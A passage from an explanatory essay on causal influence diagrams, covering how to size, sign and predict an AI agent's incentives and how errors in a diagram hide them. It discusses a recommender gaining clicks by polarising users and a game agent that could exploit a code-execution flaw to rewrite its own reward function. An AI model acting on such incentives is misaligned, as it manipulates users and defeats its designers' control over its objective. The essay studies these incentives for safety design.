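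All three sizes are in clicks per post, but ranking them together would be a mistake because only the 0.10 describes the present system. The recommender would lose that amount if an influence it already has disappeared. It would gain 0.05 from an observation it doesn't have and 0.08 from a power it doesn't have.

The sizes also depend on one another. Once the recommender observes interests, controlling opinions is worth 0.13 clicks, because polarising everyone would raise its average from 0.47 to 0.60. The two improvements together add 0.18 clicks, more than the 0.05 and 0.08 they add separately. The effect through opinions is still 0.10 for users who follow politics, but it becomes −0.10 for the others, who now see the apolitical post. A designer may therefore have to measure an incentive again after giving the system a new input.

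For a single decision, the calculation is simple in principle. The analyst finds the decision with the highest expected utility for each combination of observations, then averages over the combinations. Calculating the value of control also requires a search over the functions that the variable could follow. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) describes PyCID, an open-source Python library that handles one or several agents and can compute incentives in diagrams with a single agent. The user enters the arrows and a probability distribution for each variable other than the decisions. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) explains that an influence diagram becomes a Bayesian network, a graph that gives each variable's probabilities for every combination of its parents' values, once every decision has a policy. PyCID can therefore build on pgmpy, an existing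 library for Bayesian networks, and use standard methods to compute expected utilities.

The software can't supply the numbers, but designers who know only ranges can calculate the result at the ends of each range. Suppose that political posts raise the chance of polarisation by between 0.3 and 0.6, and that polarised users are between 0.1 and 0.3 more likely to click. Multiplying the two gives an effect through opinions of between 0.03 and 0.18. If apolitical posts had a direct advantage of 0.20, which exceeds this whole range, the designers could be sure that the recommender would show apolitical posts.

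### Signs without sizes

Designers often know which way an effect goes without knowing how large it is. A paper from the 1980s, Wellman's *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty*, sets out how much follows from directions alone. Wellman starts from an influence diagram, drops the probabilities and gives each arrow a sign. For variables that are either true or false, the arrow from $A$ to $B$ has a plus sign if

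$$\Pr(B \mid A, x) \geq \Pr(B \mid \text{not } A, x)$$

for every combination $x$ of values of $B$'s other direct causes. A minus sign reverses the inequality, a zero means the two sides are equal, and a question mark means that the direction is unknown or varies. An arrow into the utility has a plus sign if making $A$ true never lowers the utility when everything else stays the same.

Signs along a path multiply. Suppose $A$ affects $C$ only through $B$. Then

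$$\Pr(C \mid A) - \Pr(C \mid \text{not } A) = [\Pr(B \mid A) - \Pr(B \mid \text{not } A)] \times [\Pr(C \mid B) - \Pr(C \mid \text{not } B)]$$

and the sign of the product follows from the signs of the two differences. When two paths connect the same variables, their effects add, so one needs a different rule.

| Signs to combine | Along one path | Across two paths |
|---|---|---|
| + and + | + | + |
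| − and − | + | − |
| + and − | − | ? |
| + and 0 | 0 | + |
| − and 0 | 0 | − |
| ? and either + or − | ? | ? |
| ? and 0 | 0 | ? |

When one path has a positive effect and another has a negative effect, the combined effect gets a question mark because it could be positive or negative. If the first path adds 0.10, the total is positive when the second subtracts 0.05 and negative when it subtracts 0.15. The signs of the paths are the same in both cases. The question mark carries over to everything downstream unless a link with zero effect blocks it.

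In the recommender example, suppose that political posts polarise users and polarised users click more. Both arrows on the path through opinions are positive, so that path favours political posts. If users like political posts less for their own sake, the direct arrow is negative and the sign of the total effect is unknown. The designers would know that the effect on opinions favours political posts, which the bare diagram doesn't show, but not whether it outweighs the direct effect.

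If every path from the decision to the utility has the same sign, the best choice is obvious. Even when the signs differ, they can rule out bad plans. In Wellman's example, a doctor's patient may have a disease. A treatment makes a cure more likely but may have side effects. A test gives some evidence of the disease but carries a risk of complications. The doctor can test or not, and there are four possible rules for whether to treat after each result, which makes eight strategies. The signs rule out all but three: do nothing, treat without testing, or test and treat only if the result is positive.

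Testing and then treating nobody is easy to rule out. However common the disease is, this is worse than doing nothing, because the patient runs the risk of the test and goes untreated either way. Testing and treating only patients with a *negative* result is harder to rule out, because no single strategy beats it in every case. Wellman compares it with a weighted coin toss, in which the doctor skips the test and treats with a probability equal to the chance that a sick patient would test negative. The coin toss is better because sick patients get treatment as often as before, healthy ones get it less often or equally often, and nobody risks the test. Since the coin toss is a mixture of always treating and never treating, one of those two must do at least as well as the coin toss.

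The signs of the effects don't determine whether the doctor should test. Complications make testing worse, and the information makes it better only if the doctor would treat after one result and not after the other. The decision depends on whether the value of that information exceeds the harm from complications, so the doctor needs to know the sizes of the effects. Signs alone can't be used to rank incentives either, since two positive effects have the same sign whatever their sizes.

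One remedy, from *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution* (Renooij and van der Gaag, 1999), is to separate strong effects, which change a probability by at least some cut-off, from weak ones, which change it by no more than that. In the paper's example, antibiotics prevent diarrhoea by curing typhoid but also cause it by upsetting the gut bacteria, so the ordinary rules give a question mark. With a cut-off of 0.30, both links through typhoid are strong and both links through the bacteria are weak. The typhoid path then lowers the risk of diarrhoea by at least $0.30^2 = 0.09$ and the other path raises it by at most 0.09, so antibiotics never raise the risk overall.

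This works because the two paths have the same length. Two strong links guarantee a combined effect of only 0.09, while a single weak link can have an effect as large as 0.30, so Renooij and van der Gaag keep count of how many links each effect has passed through. The recommender's path through opinions has two links and its direct path has one, so even if both links through opinions are strong, their combined effect may not outweigh a weak direct effect.

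In *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, Liu and Wellman (1998) use numbers only where the signs conflict. One of their methods eliminates, step by step, the variables that cause the ambiguity. The other computes rough bounds and refines them until the direction is clear. Renooij and van der Gaag point out that these methods can resolve any conflict but need a network with all its probabilities specified. The methods save computing time but don't help a designer who lacks those probabilities.

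### When a sign describes a cause

Wellman's signs describe probabilities, so an arrow can be reversed, with some changes to the rest of the graph, and keep its sign, because evidence for an effect is also evidence for its cause. But an incentive to influence a variable depends on what would happen if the agent changed that variable. *Signed directed acyclic graphs for causal inference* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2010) gives signs to causal arrows and relates them to the direction of an intervention's effect.

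*Causal Diagrams*, a guide for epidemiologists, gives an arrow from $A$ to $Y$ a plus sign if raising $A$ shifts the distribution of $Y$ upwards or leaves it unchanged, whatever the values of $Y$'s other direct causes. The sign of a path is the product of its arrows' signs, so a path has no sign if any of its arrows lacks one.

Raising a variable's average is not enough to give an arrow a plus sign. Suppose every user reads one article, and a user subscribes after reading at least one. Political posts are then introduced, and half the users read three articles while half read none. The average rises from 1 to 1.5, but the share of subscribers falls from 100% to 50%, even though reading more never makes a user less likely to subscribe. The arrow from political posts to articles read doesn't qualify for a plus sign because the posts lower the chance that a user reads at least one article. *Properties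 of Monotonic Effects on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2009) gives other counterexamples to show that several of its results fail under looser conditions.

*General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures* (2013) defines a stricter kind of sign, a positive monotonic effect, in which the cause doesn't lower the outcome for any individual. This is hard to establish, because nobody can observe the same person with and without the cause. But it matters for a recommender that personalises its posts. The system may learn to recognise a subgroup that the diagram leaves out, and only a sign that holds for every individual is guaranteed not to reverse there.

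### Behaviour without a model

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out what can be predicted about an agent by an observer who has no model of its environment and cannot see how the agent represents it. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose the decision with the highest expected utility under it. The observer sees the agent's observations, its decisions and their outcomes, including the utility.

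Their main assumption, which they call grounding, is that the agent knows the effects of its decisions in training. For every decision $d$, the agent's model gives the same probabilities for all the variables as the real environment does:

$$\widehat{P}_d(V) = P_d(V)$$

This is plausible for an agent that learned in that environment by trial and error. The observer also needs data on every decision, including ones the trained agent would no longer choose, so the agent must have explored while the observer was watching.

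Suppose the observer wants to predict what the agent will choose when something fixes a set of variables $Z$ at the values $z$, and the agent knows this. Bellot and colleagues define the preference gap $\Delta_{d > d^*}$ as the expected utility of $d$ minus that of $d^*$, both in the agent's own model of the changed environment. The observer can't compute this gap because many models fit the data. But if the gap is positive in all of them, the agent will not choose $d^*$. Bellot and colleagues call the agent weakly predictable if the observer can exclude at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one remains.

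Their first theorem gives the exact condition. Let the utility $Y$ lie between 0 and 1, and let $c$ be what the agent observes. Imagine that the agent always chose $d$ in training. Write $a_d$ for the share of cases that would then show both $c$ and $z$, $m_d$ for the average utility in those cases, and $r_d$ for the share of cases in which $Z$ would have some value other than $z$. The observer can exclude $d^*$ if and only if, for some other decision $d$,

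$$\frac{m_d\,a_d}{a_d + r_d} > \frac{m_{d^*}\,a_{d^*} + r_{d^*}}{a_{d^*} + r_{d^*}}$$

The left side is the lowest expected utility that $d$ could have, and the right side is the highest that $d^*$ could have. If the agent observes nothing before it chooses, and the utility is always 0 or 1, the condition becomes

$$P_d(z, Y = 1) + P_{d^*}(z, Y = 0) - 1 > 0$$

In some training cases, $Z$ already had the value $z$, so fixing it there changes nothing. In the others, nobody saw what would have happened with $Z$ at $z$. To be safe, the observer must assume that in every one of these, $d$ would have failed and $d^*$ would have succeeded.

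The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 (T0 and T1 in the table). Blood pressure is either 0 or 1, and the outcome is 1 if the treatment works. Patients come in five equally common types, but nobody can see which type a patient is. The question is what the AI will prescribe to patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table shows the outcomes in training, then the outcomes with the second drug under two causal models, the true model of the environment and a rival that fits the training data equally well.

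| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Training: T0 | Training: T1 | True model, pressure fixed: T0 | True model, pressure fixed: T1 | Rival model, pressure fixed: T0 | Rival model, pressure fixed: T1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
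| Success rate | | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In training, treatment 1 is better. With blood pressure fixed, treatment 1 is still better under the true model, by 0.8 to 0.2, but treatment 0 is better under the rival model, by 0.8 to 0.4. The AI could have learned either model and would behave the same in training, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will prescribe when blood pressure is fixed.

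The two models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. Treatment 1 works for both types and treatment 0 only for type 4, which gives treatment 1 a lead of 0.2. The other three types make up 60% of patients, and nothing in the data shows how they would respond. They could all do well on treatment 0 and badly on treatment 1, or the reverse. The gap in favour of treatment 1 is therefore at least $0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4$ and at most $0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8$, so the gap in favour of treatment 0 is at least −0.8. Bellot and colleagues report these two lower bounds, −0.4 and −0.8. Since both are negative, the observer can't exclude either treatment. The data still narrow the range, because without them each lower bound would be −1.

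More data of the same kind would not have helped. When the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, each of the two probabilities in the condition is at most the share of training cases in which blood pressure was already at the fixed value. Their sum can exceed 1 only if that share is more than half, and here it is 40%. If the share were 90%, an advantage of more than 0.1 for one treatment, counted over all patients, would satisfy the condition.

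### Weaker assumptions about the agent

An actual AI may know only roughly what effects its decisions have, or may pursue a goal slightly different from the utility the observer records. Bellot and colleagues recompute the bounds for the medical AI under several weaker assumptions.

| What the observer assumes | Lower bound on treatment 1's advantage | Lower bound on treatment 0's advantage |
|---|---|---|
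| The AI knows the training effects exactly; blood pressure is fixed at 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The AI's probabilities are within 0.1 of the true ones | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues a proxy that is 1 in at least 90% of cases where the real outcome is 1 | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Blood pressure changes in an unknown way, but is 1 for 90% of new patients | −0.55 | −1 |
| Blood pressure changes in an unknown way, with no data on new patients | −1 | −1 |

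The figures −0.55 and −0.88 in the second row are estimates. Bellot and colleagues drew random probability distributions close to the true one and took the lowest gap they found, so the sample may have missed the worst case. The formula above gives −0.6 and −0.9 when each treatment's probabilities shift by the full 0.1. The bounds in the fourth row apply to patients whose blood pressure is 1. They are not tight, so an agent may be more predictable than they suggest. If the agent only approximately maximises utility, the gap must exceed some margin before the observer can rule out a decision.

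Data from several environments tighten the bounds, and experiments across enough environments may even recover the agent's causal model. Knowledge of the causal structure also helps. Both models in the table include a hidden trait of the patient that influences blood pressure and the outcome. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds tighten if an observed variable accounts for such hidden common causes. If there were no common cause at all, patients with a blood pressure of 1 in training would respond just like patients whose blood pressure the drug has fixed at 1. In training, treatment 1 worked for all such patients and treatment 0 for half, so the gap would be 0.5. The observer could then exclude treatment 0 by using the diagram and the behavioural data together, though neither would be enough alone.

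An observer can't determine some of an agent's beliefs, however much of its behaviour they see. Bellot and colleagues consider how much an agent believes a person's outcome would have differed if that person had belonged to another group. The range of answers that fit the data always has width 1 and includes zero. So behaviour alone can't show that the agent regards its decisions as unfair or as nearly fair.

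All these bounds assume unlimited data and an environment without feedback loops. They also apply to the choice between decisions, not to the size of an incentive on a variable. To apply them to incentives, an observer would have to ask how the choice would change if the variable stopped responding to the decision. For example, would a recommender still show political posts to users whose opinions couldn't change?

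### Intention and goal-directedness

Two other proposals use numbers to draw more specific conclusions than that an incentive is present. One concerns what an agent intends. Everitt and colleagues describe an earlier notion of intention, from Kleiman-Weiner and others, as more refined than the instrumental control incentive because it picks out only the variables that determine what an optimal policy does. They add that its definition is not properly formalised.

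Ward and colleagues have since given a formal definition, which Carey calls additive intent. Model A's recommender meets it, because the apolitical post would do just as well as the political one if it left users with the same opinions. If political posts are made 0.01 more attractive in themselves, the political post gets 0.43 clicks, and an apolitical post that leaves users with the same opinions gets 0.42. The influence then no longer counts as intentional, although the effect through opinions is still 0.10, or ten elevenths of the political post's advantage. The test separates influences that fully explain a choice from those that don't, but it doesn't rank two influences that both pass.

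*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a score for how well a possible goal, written as a utility function, predicts an agent's decisions. The candidate policies choose higher-utility decisions more often, and range from choosing at random to always choosing the best option. The score is how much better the best-fitting policy predicts the agent's decisions than a uniform random guess does. With two options, a perfect prediction scores 1 bit and a prediction no better than a guess scores 0.

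In Model A, the recommender always shows the political post. The goals of getting clicks and polarising users both predict this perfectly, so each scores 1 bit. The version that observes users' interests shows political posts to the half who follow politics and apolitical posts to the rest, which makes it easier to tell the two goals apart. The goal of getting clicks still scores 1 bit, but the goal of polarising users scores 0 because it gives no reason to treat the two groups differently.

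This measure ranks goals by how well each one predicts what the agent does, but it doesn't rank incentives by how much utility is at stake. A recommender that always picks the better post scores 1 bit for clicks whether the better post wins by 0.10 or by 0.005.

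## What happens when an arrow is missing or wrong?

The second limit Everitt and colleagues named in 2021 is that their method works only if the modeller knows the causal relationships. The graphical tests assume the diagram is correct, so an error in it can lead to a wrong conclusion about the agent. Leaving out a real arrow is usually more serious than adding a false one, because omitting an arrow is a much stronger claim than including one.

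An arrow from $A$ to $B$ means only that $A$ may affect $B$ directly. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) draws one whenever $A$ is an argument of the function that determines $B$. The effect may be large, tiny or confined to rare cases. A missing arrow means that the function doesn't use $A$ at all, so the omission is wrong if changing $A$ ever changes $B$ while $B$'s other direct causes and its random term stay fixed.

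In the grade predictor, for example, no arrow runs from gender to grade. This means that among students with the same education, gender makes no difference to grades, whether through biased marking, choice of course or anything else. Everitt and colleagues could stipulate this because they invented the cohort, but a real university would have to find out whether it was true of its own students.

### The grade predictor with different arrows

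The table shows how the results for race and gender change with the diagram. In every version, the program observes gender and tries to predict grades accurately.

| Diagram | Response incentive on race | Response incentive on gender |
|---|---|---|
| As drawn | yes | no |
| Gender also affects grade | yes | yes |
| Gender also affects high school | yes | yes |
| Program can't see high school | no | no |
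| Program can't see high school, and gender affects high school | no | yes |
| Program can't see high school but sees a postcode that race influences | yes | no |

If gender affects grades directly, it carries information about the grade that the high school doesn't. Gender becomes a requisite observation, and the diagram admits a response incentive on it. In the earlier numerical example, 30% of applicants from school B earned high grades. Suppose these applicants are half women and half men, that 55% of the women and 5% of the men earned high grades, and that school A has no gender gap. A program that uses gender will predict "high" for the women from school B and "low" for the men from school B, which raises its overall accuracy from 75% to 77.5%. As before, the arrow allows the incentive but doesn't guarantee it. If the figures were 40% and 20%, using gender would not change any prediction.

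Gender might instead affect which high school a student attends, for example because some schools admit only girls. Observing gender still gives the program no more useful information once it knows the school. But the diagram now admits a response incentive on gender, because a path runs from gender through the high school to the prediction. The university can remove the incentive by hiding gender from the program if gender affects only the grade, but not if it affects the high school, because the program would still respond to gender through the school.

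Hiding the high school from the program removes the response incentive on race, as Everitt and colleagues intended, but a postcode can bring it back. Even if the postcode has no effect on grades, it is evidence about race, which is evidence about the high school and therefore about education and grade. The postcode is then a requisite observation, and a path runs from race through the postcode to the prediction. While the program could still see the high school, the postcode was useless because it added no information about the grade. A university that checked the postcode before hiding the school would therefore have missed the problem. Everitt and colleagues warn that a program can gain access to a sensitive attribute through "unanticipated correlations" with its inputs.

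### Which errors hide an incentive

The test for an instrumental control incentive depends only on whether a directed path exists. Adding an arrow never breaks such a path, and deleting an arrow never creates one. An arrow with no counterpart in the real system can therefore only cause a false alarm, where the diagram allows an incentive that the system can't have. A missing arrow can cause a false clearance, where the test rules out an incentive that the system does have. A false alarm at least prompts designers to look more closely at the variable, while a false clearance gives them no reason to.

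In 2019, Everitt and colleagues gave an example from Super Mario World, where the right sequence of moves makes the game run arbitrary code. An agent that learned such a sequence could in principle rewrite its own reward function and collect the maximum reward without finishing the game. A designer who didn't know about the flaw would draw no arrow from the agent's moves to the reward function, so the test would rule out an instrumental control incentive on that function.

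Value of control is more robust to this mistake. It also covers variables that the agent can't influence, so it would flag the reward function even in the faulty diagram. Carey and colleagues saw this as a shortcoming, but it helps when the designer isn't sure what the agent can influence. Value of information has a similar use. A diagram of a poker game has no information link from the opponent's cards to the player's decision, but the cards still have value of information. Everitt and colleagues mention a player who sneaks a look at them.

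The tests for value of information, response incentives and value of control depend on which observations are requisite. An extra arrow between two variables other than the decision leaves open every route along which information passed. It therefore can't make a requisite observation nonrequisite, and here too it can only cause false alarms. An extra arrow out of the decision, however, can put a variable downstream of the decision, where the definition of value of information no longer applies.

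Information links are different because they change what the agent knows. Suppose a student's ability affects both a test score and the university grade, and the program observes only the score. The score is evidence about ability, so it is a requisite observation. If the program also observes ability, the score adds no information about the grade, and the program no longer has an incentive to use it.

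Suppose that ability predicts grades as well as the high school did in the earlier example. A program that knows a student's ability is then right 75% of the time, whether or not it also sees the test score. If the score classifies ability correctly 90% of the time, a program that sees only the score is right 70% of the time, compared with 55% for one that sees nothing. Wrongly adding an information link from ability to the prediction would therefore hide an incentive worth 0.15. If race affected test scores, perhaps because some families can pay for coaching, the same error would also hide a response incentive on race.

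An information link can also make another observation useful. Suppose coaching raises test scores but not ability or grades. Data on who had coaching can then help a program only if it also has the scores, because a high score is better evidence of ability when the student had no coaching.

| Error in the diagram | Effect on the test for instrumental control | Effect on the other three tests |
|---|---|---|
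| Extra causal arrow | false alarm | false alarm, apart from the exception above |
| Missing causal arrow | false clearance | false clearance, with the same exception |
| Reversed causal arrow | either error | either error |
| Extra or missing information link | none | either error |

Information links don't affect the test for instrumental control. The test follows paths that start at the decision, and in a diagram without cycles, no such path can return to the decision through an information link.

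### Hidden common causes

In a causal influence diagram, a common cause of two variables needs its own node, even if nobody can measure it. Bareinboim and colleagues instead draw a dashed two-headed arrow between two variables that share an unobserved cause. In either convention, leaving out the common cause amounts to claiming there isn't one.

Suppose the grade predictor also receives data on whether an applicant attended a summer course, which has no effect on grades. If family income affects both attendance and grades, attendance is evidence about the grade. A diagram without income would rule out any incentive to use attendance, and any response incentive on variables that influence attendance.

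Leaving out a common cause that the decision doesn't affect can't by itself hide an instrumental control incentive, because no path from the decision runs through that cause. But it can lead the modeller to get other arrows wrong. Suppose young users click more often and are also easier to polarise. Polarised users will then click more than others even if opinions have no effect on clicks. A modeller who overlooks age may draw an arrow from opinions to clicks and wrongly conclude that the agent has an incentive to influence opinions. An omitted common cause can also offset a real effect of opinions on clicks, so that the two look unrelated and the modeller leaves out the arrow.

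Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example in which a hidden cause reverses the apparent ranking of two treatments. Patients' ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. Doctors give treatment 0 to patients aged 0.8 or over and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients recover if their age is below 0.4 under treatment 0, or below, say, 0.3 under treatment 1. So 40% of all patients would recover under treatment 0 and 30% under treatment 1. But in the doctors' records, nobody on treatment 0 recovered, because they were all old, while 37.5% of those on treatment 1 did. An analyst who left age out of the diagram would expect an agent that maximises recoveries to choose treatment 1, but an agent that had tried both treatments on patients of all ages would choose treatment 0.

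### Variables that are too coarse or absent

A diagram can miss an incentive even when all its arrows are correct, because the relevant variable may be missing. If a modeller draws the recommender with only posts, clicks and an arrow from posts to clicks, the arrow is correct because posts do affect clicks. But the diagram has no node for opinions, so none of the tests can flag them.

Merging two variables can also hide an incentive. Carey and colleagues describe an imaginary program that predicts car accidents from a person's address and marital status. In their diagram, race affects where people live, and address affects how many accidents are recorded but not how many happen. The program is scored against the records, so the address is useful for prediction, and the diagram admits a response incentive on race. A modeller who used one node for both recorded and actual accidents might leave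 out the arrow from address, reasoning correctly that an address doesn't cause accidents. The address would then look useless, and the diagram would no longer show the incentive on race.

Coarse categories cause a similar problem. Suppose that "school B" in the grade example is really two schools, one where 60% of students earn high grades and one where nobody does, and that an applicant's race determines which of the two they attend. The program receives only the label "B". Knowing race would then raise its accuracy from 75% to 80%, but race has no value of information according to the diagram, because the high school blocks all information from race to the grade.

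Merging variables can make a diagram show a control incentive that the agent doesn't have. If posts affect users' political views but not their taste in sport, and clicks depend on taste in sport but not on political views, the recommender has no incentive to influence either. A diagram that combines the two into a single "user preferences" node would show a false path from posts to clicks.

### Why data seldom settle the diagram

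Data collected without intervening in a system can show which variables are statistically independent, but several diagrams can imply the same independences. The chains $A \to B \to C$ and $A \leftarrow B \leftarrow C$ and the fork $A \leftarrow B \to C$ all imply only one independence, between $A$ and $C$ given $B$. No amount of such data can distinguish these three diagrams without further assumptions.

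Diagrams that fit the same data can imply different incentives. In Model A of the recommender, users' opinions affect their clicks. Suppose instead that this arrow points the other way, so that clicking on a post and reading it changes a user's mind. Of the users who see a political post, 42% click, and 71% of those who click become polarised, compared with 52% of those who don't. Of the users who see an apolitical post, 32% click, and 16% of those who click become polarised, compared with 7% of those who don't. Apart from rounding, these figures give the same probability as Model A for every combination of post, opinion and click.

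In Model A, the recommender gains 0.10 clicks through its influence on opinions. In the reversed version, it gains none that way, because opinions form after the click and don't affect it. Showing users random posts wouldn't show which version is right, since both predict the same results for each post. To find out, someone would have to change users' opinions in some other way, or check whether their opinions changed before they clicked.

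In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues make the same point with two pairs of small diagrams, each containing a causally correct diagram and a faulty one. One faulty diagram omits an arrow from a variable to the utility, and the other reverses an arrow between two variables. The diagrams in each pair give identical joint probabilities under every policy, but only the correct one gives the right incentives.

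The order of events rules out some of these alternatives. For example, a student's grade can't affect their race. But the order doesn't show whether an earlier variable affects a later one or only shares a cause with it.

Researchers who infer diagrams from data usually assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the diagram's structure makes them so. Meek's result suggests that exact violations are rare, but researchers can't distinguish a weak effect from no effect in a limited sample. An analyst who deletes every arrow that the data don't clearly support will tend to delete the arrows for weak effects, and each deletion can lead the analyst to wrongly rule out an incentive.

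Data on decisions can also leave the decision-maker's objective unclear. Everitt and colleagues (2019) discuss a well-known case in which Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than of men because women applied to more competitive departments. They imagine two universities that both use the applicant's choice of department. One wants to fit the right number of students into each department, while the other secretly wants to change the balance of men and women and uses department as a proxy for gender. The second university's diagram has an arrow from gender to the objective, and gender may have value of information. Both diagrams have the same path from gender to the admission decision, so an outsider may be unable to tell which is correct, though someone who trains a machine learning system knows what objective they gave it.

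### The argument of Miller, Milli and Hardt

In a footnote to their 2020 paper, Carey and colleagues credit other researchers with a stronger claim, that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions. The work they cite is about people who change their behaviour in response to an algorithm that judges them. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) describe a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who know this may contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the company's rule leads applicants to improve. If skilled engineers only tend to contribute more, applicants raise their scores without becoming more skilled, which the paper calls gaming. The arrow runs from contributions to skill in the first case and from skill to contributions in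 the second.

Write $Y$ for skill and $Y_{\Delta(f)}$ for the skill that applicants would have after responding to the rule $f$. The improvement is then

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y_{\Delta(f)}] - \mathbb{E}[Y]$$

Miller and colleagues consider a procedure that receives the joint probabilities of the variables and the cost of changing each one. It either returns a rule with positive improvement or reports that none exists. They prove that anyone who had such a procedure, and knew which variables are directly connected, could use it to find the direction of every arrow:

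1. Choose two connected variables, $X_i$ and $X_j$, and treat $X_j$ as the quality to improve.
2. Set the costs so that people can change $X_i$ for free, while changing anything else costs more than any score could repay.
3. Run the procedure. If $X_i$ causes $X_j$, some change to $X_i$ improves $X_j$, so the procedure returns a rule. If the arrow points the other way, no change to $X_i$ can affect $X_j$, so the procedure reports failure.

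One run for each connection gives the direction of every arrow. Observational data alone generally can't do this, so no procedure that uses only such data and the costs can always find a rule that leads to improvement. The proof assumes that some change to each direct cause raises the average of its effect, which isn't always true. If $Y = \varepsilon X$, where $\varepsilon$ is independent of $X$ and averages zero, changing $X$ alters the spread of $Y$ but not its average.

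Knowing the arrows isn't enough either, because people's responses also depend on how hard each change is to make. In another example from the paper, a rule rewards only a feature $Z$ that is an effect of the target quality, not a cause. The rule can still improve that quality if the easiest way to raise $Z$ also changes one of the quality's causes. For instance, a coding test doesn't make anyone a better engineer, but applicants may find it easier to practise programming than to learn tricks for the test.

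Miller and colleagues describe their findings as "not hardness results per se". They show that designing rules for improvement requires causal knowledge, but not that this knowledge is unobtainable. Later work in the field tends to start from an assumed diagram. For example, *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) assumes a simple graph of causal, non-causal and unobserved variables, then trains a classifier that accounts for changes in both people's features and their true outcomes.

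The theorem supports a narrower claim than the footnote's, because it concerns only what happens to skill when applicants respond. The company can use its own scoring rule and the cost of contributing to work out that applicants have an incentive to contribute more, without knowing whether contributions improve skill. Value of information is another partial exception. Everitt and colleagues noted in 2021 that their results on it don't require the diagram to be causal. A university needs records of gender, high school and grades to find out whether gender would help predict grades, but it doesn't need to know why those variables are related. The footnote's claim does hold for instrumental control incentives, as the two versions of Model A show. They have the same objective and data, and only the direction of one arrow determines whether the recommender gains by influencing opinions.

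### Repeating the analysis on several diagrams

As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues suggested in 2019 repeating the analysis for each plausible diagram. Five doubtful arrows give 32 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly.

Repeating the analysis can show designers which uncertain arrows affect the result, so they know what to investigate before spending money on data or experiments. In the grade predictor, the path from race through high school already allows a response incentive on race, so a university testing for one doesn't need to know whether race also affects education directly. It does need to know whether gender affects grades or the choice of high school, because either arrow would change the result for gender.

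To test for instrumental control incentives, a designer can put every doubtful arrow into one diagram. Extra arrows can't remove these incentives, so if the combined diagram has no path from the decision through the variable to a utility node, none of the candidate diagrams has one. However, this produces more false alarms. Suppose one theory is that users' opinions are fixed but affect what they click, and another is that posts change opinions but users click out of habit. Under either theory alone, the recommender has no incentive to influence opinions, but in a diagram with the arrows from both, it does. The method also fails when an arrow points in opposite directions in different candidates, because the combined diagram would contain a cycle. For the other three tests, the designer also has to know the information links or try each combination of them separately.

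When the candidate diagrams give different answers, the analysis doesn't show which is correct. Three diagrams that rule out an incentive aren't more credible than one that allows it just because there are more of them, especially if all three omit the same arrow because nobody had evidence for it. A designer who worries more about missing an incentive than about a needless redesign has reason to act on the one diagram that allows it.

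Agreement among the listed diagrams is reassuring only if one of them includes every arrow that matters. The designers of a game-playing agent could compare diagrams with and without each arrow they were unsure about, yet still omit the arrow from the agent's moves to its reward function because they hadn't realized that moves could make the game run new code.

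## How much of the causal structure follows from design choices?

Everitt and colleagues partly answer the problem of unknown arrows by arguing that many arrows follow from how designers build an agent and its objective. For example, a university knows whether its grade predictor observes a student's high school, even if it doesn't yet know whether gender affects grades. How much this helps depends on which arrows an incentive runs through.

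### Which arrows the designers set

The table sorts the parts of the recommender's diagram by what determines them.

| Part of the diagram | What determines it |
|---|---|
| model of user opinions → posts | the designers, who choose the program's inputs |
| clicks as the utility | the designers, who choose the objective |
| original opinions → model of user opinions | partly the designers, who choose the data, and partly how much users reveal |
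| original opinions → influenced opinions | the users |
| posts → influenced opinions | the users |
| posts → clicks | the users |
| influenced opinions → clicks | the users |

The instrumental control incentive on opinions depends on the path from posts through influenced opinions to clicks. Users determine whether posts change their opinions and whether those opinions affect what they click. The designers made the path matter by rewarding clicks, but they can't determine from their own code whether it exists, so the design choices do little to establish this incentive.

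Changing the objective helps more. Designers who reward the output of a scoring program instead of clicks, which depend on people, know which arrows lead into the utility node. They wrote the program, and its output depends only on its inputs.

Details of training can also add or remove an arrow. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) compares two ways of training a question-answering system. In ordinary supervised learning, the system's answers can't affect the source of the correct labels, so no path runs from answer to label. In the earlier share-price example, traders read the prediction before the market sets the price that serves as the label, so a path runs from prediction to label. An engineer who switches from historical prices to live ones adds this path, even if the model stays the same.

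### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The recommender still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, so it looks for posts that suit the user.

They add the condition that the click model must predict what the original user would do, without "baking in" the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. A variant of Model A shows why. Suppose the recommender chooses between an apolitical and a political feed, each a long series of posts. An unpolarised user clicks on 32% of apolitical posts and 30% of political ones, and a polarised user's click rate is 20 percentage points higher on either feed. As before, the apolitical feed polarises 10% of users and the political feed 60%.

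| What the recommender's reward measures | Apolitical feed | Political feed | Feed it chooses | Users polarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual clicks | 0.34 | 0.42 | political | 60% |
| Clicks predicted from users who had followed neither feed | 0.32 | 0.30 | apolitical | 10% |
| Clicks predicted from users who had already followed the feed | 0.34 | 0.42 | political | 60% |

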